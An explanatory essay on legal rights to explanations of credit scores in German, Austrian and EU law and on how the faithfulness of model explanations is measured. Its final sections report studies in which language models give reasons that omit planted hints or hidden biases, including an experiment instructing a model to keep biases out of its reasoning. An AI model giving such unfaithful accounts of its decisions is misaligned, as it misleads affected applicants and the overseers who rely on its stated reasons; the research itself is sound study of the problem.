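On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the reasoning is almost identical in all four.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the first case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent the claimant a table of all the scores it had passed to its customers over the previous twelve months. For each score, the table listed the probability that the claimant would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history. The probabilities SCHUFA had given to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The letter also contained a "base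 score" of 20.22%.

The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced the score, and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, or informative value. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set the orders aside and sent all four cases back to Dresden, mainly because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimants. The Federal Court held that a right to an explanation arises only if a third party relied decisively on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also found "most strongly" and "informative value" too vague for a court order.

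The base score may fall outside the right entirely. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to anyone else. If the Dresden court finds that this is true, no bank can have relied on the score. An explanation of the score could then be accurate and clear but have no legal link to a bank's refusal, because it would tell the claimant nothing about why the bank refused.

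### Who has to prove that the score mattered

A refused customer cannot see how the bank made its decision, so they usually could not prove that the score was decisive. The Federal Court of Justice therefore eased the burden of proof. Claimants have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected with it, made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on this. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule.

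The presumption would not have helped the Austrian mail-order customer, because the lower court had found no adverse decision. In Germany, it departs from the stricter approach of six appeal courts. One of them, in OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), had left the burden of proof with the affected person, reasoning that a credit bureau can't see how its customers make decisions either. That objection is reasonable, and the presumption does not give SCHUFA any more insight. The Federal Court relied on the EU principle that people must be able to enforce their rights in practice. The right is worth little if the claimant must prove everything when each of the three parties has only part of the information.

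The court also considered the argument that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves. It answered that such a duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. A court could give the same answer to a lender that defended itself with an internal policy requiring loan officers to review every refusal. The policy is evidence of what the officers were supposed to do, but the lender would need something like a log of their work to show what they did.

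### What SCHUFA's letter lacked

SCHUFA won the appeals, but the judgments set out what it must explain if a score was decisive, and the 2023 letter would not be enough. Pfitzer reports that a list of data types with ratings between "++" and "–" is insufficient. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind those ratings and how it weighs the data types against one another. It must also explain anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. Following the CJEU, the court does not require a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation.

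The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret. A court or supervisory authority must weigh even a genuine trade secret against the claimant's interest.

Some of the explanations in the loan example would probably fail this standard. "Income and time in job each lowered your result by 0.5" gives a kind of weighting but leaves out the criteria, which are the two minimums. An applicant who read it still could not tell whether the lender had applied its rule correctly.

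The Federal Court sided with SCHUFA on informative value. The GDPR gives people no right to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is, which limits what they can do with the explanation. Someone may learn that SCHUFA gave a short credit history a lot of weight but not whether a short history predicts missed payments, which may be what matters in a complaint that the score is unfair. According to Pfitzer, a new German rule starts from this gap. The rule is in the Federal Data Protection Act and took effect on 20 November 2026.

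Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects to its condition. People cannot find out how SCHUFA weighs their data until they have lost the loan or the flat, which in Hubrig's view reduces the right of access from a tool for self-determination to a way of limiting damage afterwards. The words "at least" in Article 15 leave room for a broader right, but neither the German nor the Austrian court relied on them. Their reading fits the CJEU's view that the explanation is mainly for contesting a decision. It does less for people who want to check in advance whether an organisation is processing their data lawfully, which the CJEU also considers a purpose of the right of access.

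### Has a court checked an explanation against the system?

None of the courts in these cases compared an explanation with how the system actually worked. The Vienna Administrative Court came closest, because it had strong reasons to doubt what D&B had told CK. According to the information she received, including a score, her credit standing was very good. Yet the phone company had refused her based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

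The Vienna judges appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what D&B should disclose:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

With this information CK, or someone helping her, could recalculate the score. But a company could supply a formula other than the one it uses that still gives the right result for one customer. The expert therefore also wanted a list of the scores D&B had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. If the lender in the loan example claimed to refuse everyone who earns less than €30,000, a list of its other decisions that included an approved applicant with an income of €27,000 would disprove the claim. A list without such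 exceptions would not prove the claim, but it would make an invented rule much harder to maintain.

The Vienna judges asked the CJEU whether the law requires explanations to be faithful, so that information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine whether the decision was actually based on it. They feared that otherwise any organisation could give incorrect information and the right to this information would be useless. The CJEU combined this question with two others and never answered it with a yes or a no. On accuracy, it discussed only whether people can check that their personal data are correct, a right that comes from another part of Article 15.

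The court addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal. If D&B had not sent her the assessment it made for the phone company, she was entitled to see that assessment and to have D&B explain how it reached the result. But this only gives CK a second explanation from a company whose first one she had reason to distrust, and she has no better way to check it.

The procedure for trade secrets could allow courts to check whether an explanation is accurate. The Vienna judges had asked whether a court that receives secret material should verify the explanation given to the affected person against it. The CJEU confirmed that the court must receive the material, but described the court's task as weighing interests. Nothing in the judgment prevents a judge who has the actual rule from comparing it with the explanation sent to the customer. However, the procedure begins only when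 an organisation claims secrecy, so an organisation that sends a clear but false explanation and makes no such claim does not have to show the judge anything under this procedure.

In the German cases, the Federal Court of Justice noticed that the scores in SCHUFA's letter varied widely. It did so by comparing entries within the letter, so a false but consistent explanation would have passed. Rijo notes that the parties still disagree about how much each type of data affects the scores. The Dresden court may therefore have to look beyond SCHUFA's description, but the Federal Court's requirements specify only what SCHUFA must explain, not how to verify it.

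Supervisory authorities are better placed to check, because Article 58 of the GDPR entitles them to all the information they need for their work. The most prominent decision of 2026, the Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber, did not depend on such a check. The fine became public in August. Gore-Langton (2026) describes it in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* as the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two legal grounds for the fine, Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR.

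The Article 22 breach was that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts with no human review from 2018 to 2022, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Article 13 covers only what a company tells people in advance. The regulator could therefore establish both breaches without asking whether Uber had truthfully told any driver why the software had blocked them. Uber has appealed.

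## Whether an explanation matches what the system did

The courts in those cases did not decide how to check an explanation against the system that made the decision. Computer scientists have devised many tests of faithfulness, but the same explanation can pass one test and fail another, even when the model is as simple as the lender's two minimums.

### What counts as faithful

A plausible explanation may not match what the system did. A refusal letter that cites an unpaid bill would convince most readers whether or not the model used that bill, because unpaid bills often lead to refusals. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a map meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on to identify a Siberian husky. The map seems convincing, but it is almost the same as the map for the label "transverse flute".

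Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines as how often a model's predictions are correct, whatever the reasons for them. If the refused applicant would have repaid the loan, the model made a mistake, but the lender can still correctly explain how the model reached its decision.

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes unstable methods, where shifting all the inputs by a constant can transform the explanation without changing the model's predictions. This is a reason to doubt the explanation. But retraining can produce a model that weighs the inputs differently, and then a faithful explanation has to change too.

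The official commentary on US refusal notices contains two parts of the idea of faithfulness. As Shanklin and colleagues quote it, the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. In other words, the explanation must name no irrelevant factors and omit no relevant ones. A further part is full coverage, which means that the explanation holds for every case it is supposed to describe. For if-then rules such as anchors, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define a measure of this called precision:

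precision = P(the condition holds and the decision is the same) / P(the condition holds)

The rule "If income is below €30,000, the application fails" has a precision of 1. If the rule's threshold were €32,000 instead, and the lender approved a tenth of the people below it, the precision would be 0.9 because the rule would be wrong about those people.

An explanation can avoid falsehood by containing almost no information. One example is "The model refused you because its output was a refusal." Günther and colleagues point out that such tautologies are perfectly faithful but useless. This explanation fails only the requirement to omit nothing relevant, and the hard part is deciding what is relevant.

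### One refusal, several comparisons

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, always compare the applicant with someone else. The contribution of feature j, out of d features, is

Φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of the other features. v(J) is the model's result when the features in J have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. With two features, both weights are ½.

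The refused applicant earns €28,000 and has been in the job for one year. The table gives the model's results for two reference people, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

| Details taken from the refused applicant | Reference earns €40,000, five years in job | Reference earns €25,000, five years in job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 0 |
| Job tenure only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

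As before, income and job tenure contribute −0.5 each when the comparison is the person on €40,000, who meets both conditions. When the comparison is the person on €25,000, who fails on income, each contributes ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.

A third method changes one of the refused applicant's details at a time. The model still refuses the applicant if the income rises to €40,000 but the tenure stays at one year, or if the tenure rises to five years but the income stays too low. This method therefore also gives both features zero, even though it uses the approved applicant as its reference.

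SHAP usually averages over a group of reference people. For this applicant, comparison with each approved person gives −0.5 for each feature, and with each refused person, 0. For the same rule and the same applicant, each feature therefore gets −0.4 if the lender approved 80% of the group and −0.1 if it approved 20%.

All these numbers are correct, but they come from different comparisons. Both shortfalls separate this applicant from one the lender approved. Fixing only one of them would not have changed the result. The model treated this applicant the same as the other person it refused, so there is no difference between those two to explain. "Income contributed nothing" is misleading if the reader doesn't know which comparison the lender means, and nobody can call an attribution faithful without stating the comparison behind it.

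Some researchers regard such zeros as errors. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which exact Shapley values are zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. Here a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the outcome and would no longer do so if any condition were removed. Income and tenure are both relevant to the refusal by that definition, yet both get zero when the comparison is with the person on €25,000.

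Conversely, an irrelevant feature can receive a non-zero score. If an applicant with €28,000 and five years in the job is compared with a refused person who has €40,000 and one year, income gets −0.5 and tenure gets +0.5. Tenure is irrelevant by the definition, because five years in a job guarantees nobody a refusal. But this applicant's tenure was better than the other person's and would have counted in their favour. The +0.5 is an error if the reader wants the grounds for the refusal, but not if they want a comparison between the two people.

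### Testing by changing the inputs

Many tests of faithfulness change the features that an explanation names and watch the output. Let s be the model's support for the decision, so that a refusal now counts as 1 and an approval as 0. Two common measures, which their inventors designed for text, are

comprehensiveness = s(application) − s(application without the named features)

sufficiency = s(application) − s(application with only the named features)

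For a loan application, "without" can mean replacing a feature's value with that of the applicant on €40,000. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the refusal should disappear when the stated reasons are removed, and low sufficiency, because those reasons should be enough to produce the refusal.

| Named reason | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
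| Income and job tenure | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Unpaid phone bill | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both measures detect the invented phone bill. But "income" gets the worst possible result for comprehensiveness, because the short tenure still causes a refusal, and the best possible result for sufficiency.

Another measure, infidelity, tests the numbers in an attribution. It is the average of (predicted change − observed change)², so lower is better. If the tester replaces only one feature at a time, the Shapley values predict a change of 0.5 but the model's output does not change, so they score 0.25. An attribution that gives both features zero scores a perfect 0. If the tester also replaces both features together, and does so a third of the time, the ranking reverses, with the Shapley values scoring 1/6 and the zeros scoring 1/3.

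Changing inputs can also create impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for such an applicant may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

### Testing with a stand-in

Other tests build a simple stand-in for the model and compare the outputs of the two. The simplest measure is how often they agree. Rudin shows how this can mislead, using the example of COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear stand-in that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a stand-in can predict COMPAS's scores well from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Someone with access to the model could check whether changing race alone ever changes the score.

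Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, build the stand-in from the explanation itself. They read off each feature's effect, add the effects up and compare the total with the model's output on new cases:

R² = 1 − Σ(model − stand-in)² / Σ(model − model's average)²

They fit nothing except the overall level, because a flexible stand-in could learn things from the data that the explanation does not contain.

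An explanation that adds up separate effects can't match the loan rule's output exactly, but it can still reproduce every decision. Suppose half of all applicants meet each minimum, independently of the other, so a quarter get the loan. If approval counts as 1 and denial as 0, the best sum of separate effects is 0.75 for people who meet both minimums, 0.25 for those who meet one and −0.25 for those who meet neither. Each sum is off by 0.25, so R² is 1 − 0.0625/0.1875, or about 0.67. Yet approving everyone whose sum is above 0.5 gives the same decisions as the rule.

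Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures by damaging explanations on purpose. The infidelity measure failed to detect a scrambled explanation. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on few features scored the damaged version higher, which is less surprising because they don't test whether an explanation is true. A good score in a technical file therefore proves little until someone has shown that the measure can detect a bad explanation.

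### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues set out to explain these disagreements and to find grounds for choosing between tests. They write each test in one general form:

Faith(e) = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω) ]

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which comparisons ω the tester makes. ℓ is the rule for scoring how well the model's response in each comparison fits the explanation, and A combines the scores, usually by taking their mean. The tester must not use the model's answers to choose the comparisons.

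Eight published measures can be written in this form without changing how they rank explanations. Infidelity and one other test whether the contributions predict or track changes in the output. Comprehensiveness and two similar measures test whether disturbing the named features changes the output. Sufficiency and the other two test whether the named features support the output by themselves, or whether disturbing all the other features leaves the output unchanged.

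To show that the measures conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then compare three attributions. Where a measure needs named features, they use the two highest-ranked ones.

| Contributions given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
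|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores better on one of the two measures. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, rather than a word researchers use in different senses or a single property they measure with different errors. They say an explanation has to be accurate about the model, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of features does not specify one. Naming income can mean that the refusal depended on income or that income was enough for the refusal. In the loan example only the second is true, which is why the two measures disagreed.

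This argument is persuasive for tests that observe a fixed model from outside, which are the only tests the formula covers. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation would want evidence that none of the eight measures provides.

A choice can be justified on explanatory, institutional or normative grounds. Explanatory grounds concern the form of the explanation and what it explains. Institutional grounds come from the rules on what an organisation must disclose, and normative grounds come from the purposes of disclosure.

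### The Wells Fargo refusal notice

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure for US refusal notices, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history, and names the factors with the largest Shapley values against an approved applicant. Choosing k factors in this way is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest value of

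Corr( s(x) − s(x with the factors in D replaced), share of the k named factors that are in D )

where s is the log-odds of default that the model predicts for applicant x, and D is a random group of factors drawn with Shapley weights. A notice scores well if replacing more of its named factors tends to go with a larger fall in predicted risk.

The procedure leaves open which approved applicant to compare against. All three kinds of consideration favour someone who only just qualified. The notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the example methods in the official commentary compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with an outstanding applicant does that less well. The researchers'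 illustration instead uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. In the loan example the choice makes no difference, because the model only checks whether each minimum is met.

Factors that act together are harder to treat. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that gives the two largest factors as reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the full 4. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

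Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve alone solves that problem but fails in the loan example, where it gives no weight to either income or tenure. Splitting a joint effect works well when either fault is enough for a refusal, but badly when the penalty applies only if both are present. The rules don't define which treatment identifies a "principal" reason, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. They recommend that whoever tests an explanation publish the choices behind the test and the reasons for them. That would at least make it harder for a lender to pick whichever method produces the most convenient reasons.

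### Mathematical limits on feature attribution

Stating the claim does not guarantee that an attribution can support it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees only the contributions and wants to know how the model behaves near the applicant, for instance whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. Complete means that the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the average for the reference group. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would have had alone. For any such method,

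specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of answering correctly when the claim under test is false, and specificity is the worst-case chance when it is true. Nobody can guarantee doing better than a coin toss.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference group must fall outside the range of interest. Second, the model must come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple functions made of straight segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks are this flexible. One can then leave the model unchanged near the applicant and alter it elsewhere until the contributions take any desired value, although this problem does not arise for linear models.

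This is a worst case, so real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and found that SHAP performed close to guessing there too, although simpler local methods sometimes did better on tabular data. They recommend querying the model repeatedly instead of using attributions. For example, a lender that wants to know whether a higher income would have changed a decision can enter the higher income and check the model's output.

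Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation lets its recipient rule out anything about the model's behaviour on other cases. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations, anchors with exceptions, or counterfactuals found by ordinary search lets the recipient rule anything out. For example, an applicant who learns that €30,000 and two years would have been enough can't be sure that €31,000 and two years would be, unless they also know that the model is simple. The result assumes tabular data and a recipient who wants certainty rather than high probability. Anchors without exceptions and counterfactuals that are provably the nearest do provide information about complex models.

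*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves, with the help of a proof-checking program, a limit on rankings of features by their overall importance. The proof assumes that two features are so closely related that retraining can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking that includes every feature must place one of the two above the other. If that order stays the same for both models, it is wrong for one of them. In the paper's example, income and the debt-to-income ratio might each come top in about half of 20 retrained models.

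A refusal notice can accurately name income as the main factor if the particular model that the lender used to refuse the applicant relied mostly on income. Caraker and colleagues therefore overstate the problem for refusal notices when they call a compliance report that names income as the main factor a coin flip. Their solution, averaging the contributions over 25 or more retrained models, gives stable rankings with ties but describes a collection of models that was never used to make a decision. It is better suited to claims about what lenders' data generally support than to explaining one refusal.

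### Models that people can read directly

Rudin proposes avoiding these problems by using readable models for important decisions. She argues that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. She calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, if 1% of entries had typing errors, more than half of all COMPAS forms would contain at least one.

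Her argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A local explanation can be exactly right about one decision without standing in for the model. For example, "any income below €30,000 leads to refusal" is true, even though it is only half the lender's rule. For a complex model, however, someone still has to establish that such a rule has no exceptions.

Evidence that opaque models are more accurate in lending is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. The newest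 pretrained models, which are opaque, performed best on average, and their lead was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. But the paper also cites several readable methods that lose little accuracy. A lender that claims it needs an opaque model should therefore have to show the accuracy gap on its own data.

People may be unable to follow even a model that is readable in principle. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that trees and rule lists become harder to follow as they grow, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that readable models with interacting features can show patterns that contradict financial intuition. Rudin acknowledges that readable models also face a commercial obstacle, because a company that sells individual predictions earns little from a rule that its customers can apply themselves.

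The lender's two minimums are a readable model, and the Shapley values for it still conflicted. Because the model is readable, the lender can instead state the rule itself, which needs no attribution. A lender with a readable scorecard of 40 items would still have to select the principal reasons for a notice, but anyone with the scorecard could check the selection.

Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes than explain them afterwards. Such verification may be better evidence that a credit model works, but an applicant who was refused credit can't learn from it whether the lender had the wrong income on file.

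### How much faithfulness the law needs

No law discussed so far requires an explanation to match the model in every respect. US creditors may leave out minor reasons, and the EU's highest court does not want every step described, but neither rule permits false reasons.

How much an organisation can omit from an explanation depends on its legal duty. "Income and length of employment" may be enough for a US notice, but an applicant contesting the refusal under the GDPR also needs to know the minimum for each. An engineer looking for defects can work with explanations that are often wrong, because a false alarm only wastes time.

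An average faithfulness score is weak evidence that any particular explanation is accurate. Suppose a lender writes 10,000 refusal letters using a stand-in for its model that gives the model's true reasons 90% of the time. A supervisor who wants to know broadly what drives refusals might accept that error rate. But 1,000 people would receive false reasons, and each has an individual right to the true ones, which the 9,000 accurate letters do not satisfy.

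The lender can check a single letter directly by running the same version of the model on the applicant's file with altered figures. In the loan example, three extra runs are enough. An income of €30,000 with one year in the job leads to a refusal, as does €28,000 with two years, while €30,000 with two years leads to an approval. With those results on file, the lender can support the sentence "Either shortfall was enough for a refusal, and you would have had to repair both."

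## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

Suppose the lender replaces its two-condition rule with a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and asks it to decide each application and give reasons. The model might reply: "Refused. An income of €28,000 is too low for this loan, and one year in the job does not show stable employment." The lender could paste that into a refusal letter without using SHAP or any other explanation method. Under the old rule, anyone could check the letter against the two minimums, but the model's reasons can't be checked this way because it applies no rule that a person can read.

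### Reasons before the answer, reasons after it, and the computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates each from all the text so far. If it writes its reasons before the decision, in what researchers call a chain of thought, they become part of the input to the decision and can influence it. The application being decided is also part of the input, so a detail in it can affect the decision without appearing in the reasons. Reasons that the model writes after the decision can't have influenced it. They may still be accurate, but the model generates them to follow a decision it has already written.

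Many newer systems, called reasoning models, produce a long chain of thought that the user may never see, followed by an answer with a short statement of reasons. The refusal letter would come from the answer. Neither text is a record of the computation, which consists of billions of arithmetic operations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and still reach the right answer without writing a correction.

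The lender could also keep its exact rule and use a language model only to write the letters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested 20 models on this task, using real rule systems such as those for US public housing. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations gave a reason that actually applied. The lender could catch errors by comparing each letter with the rule. When the language model makes the decision itself, researchers have to test its reasons by experiment.

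### Experiments with planted hints

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers change one factor in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that factor. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not.

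In a 2023 experiment, researchers steered GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers by reordering the options, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the reordering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor favoured it or that the model itself had chosen it before. In the 10,276 cases where a hint succeeded, the models acknowledged it in their chain of thought between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints about a previous answer. Three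 ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis of much the same data, checks the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor".

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
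| Chain of thought omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an extreme case, the hint appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 answers. A lender that kept only the letters from such a model would lose most of the evidence of what had influenced the model. The counts are rough because words on the search list, such as "source" or "evaluation", can appear for other reasons, and a model may have given the hinted answer by mistake rather than because of the hint.

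### Loan applications that differ in one sentence

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions about applications instead of artificial quiz hints. It tested seven models from 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. A separate language model proposed factors that might matter, such as the applicant's sex or the tone of the application. For each factor, the researchers generated two versions of an application, meant to differ only in that factor. They flagged the factor if it had a statistically significant effect on the approval rate and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions received different decisions.

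On loans, five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points and usually did not cite sex. Two models favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 points and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. One pair of applications differed only in a single sentence about religion. The model refused one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each letter, read alone, would give a correct figure and a sensible reason.

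These effects are averages, and a single flipped decision may be due to chance or incidental wording. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases and keep them out of its reasoning, and the method detected 85% of them.

A factor that a model mentions in its reasons may have played a different part in the decision from the one the model describes. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's heritage and then dismissed it as irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention, whether or not it is true. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increased probability in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Those rationales are not necessarily false, because a model can take a factor into account without changing its decision, but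 a reader could not tell from them which factors were decisive.

### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint. When they let the models try repeatedly, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or formatting.

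This is a good objection to calling all such reasoning a sham, but it helps a lender less. The lender sends one letter, not sixteen, and under US law that letter must include every principal reason. If the omitted factor decided the case, the lender has breached that duty even if everything in the letter is true.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well stated reasons help to predict further decisions. A second model saw one decision, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without the reasons. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons deliver:

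gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasons raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons from another model that had made the same decision. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

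But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five of the predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. An applicant can't tell from this rate, or from any average faithfulness score, whether the explanation they received is one of the misleading ones.

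Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' stated reasons with a method that a lender could copy. Small models chose between candidate answers to a quiz question, then named a fact as missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile contained the fact. For the others, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one run with three models, the models chose the rejected candidate more often after this change than after the addition of an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57). With three other models, or with more candidates, the difference was not statistically reliable. If a refusal cites a missing payslip, the lender can likewise check the file and, if the payslip is missing, add one and run the model again.

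### An audit of résumé screening

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited four language models as résumé screeners. The researchers wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, starting from one that met every requirement and removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. The models gave their judgements in six forms, including a yes or no, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications and a choice between two résumés. The researchers also varied names and the order of presentation, and tested whether text inside a résumé or people without authority could change the outcome.

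The effect of removing three required qualifications depended greatly on the form of the judgement. Every model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker candidate less often in only two. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 and still shortlisted the candidate every time. On the checklist, it detected only 26% of the removed qualifications, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. A justification based on qualifications would leave out this effect of order. Names had little systematic effect, except that one model's scores differed between several ethnic and gender groups.

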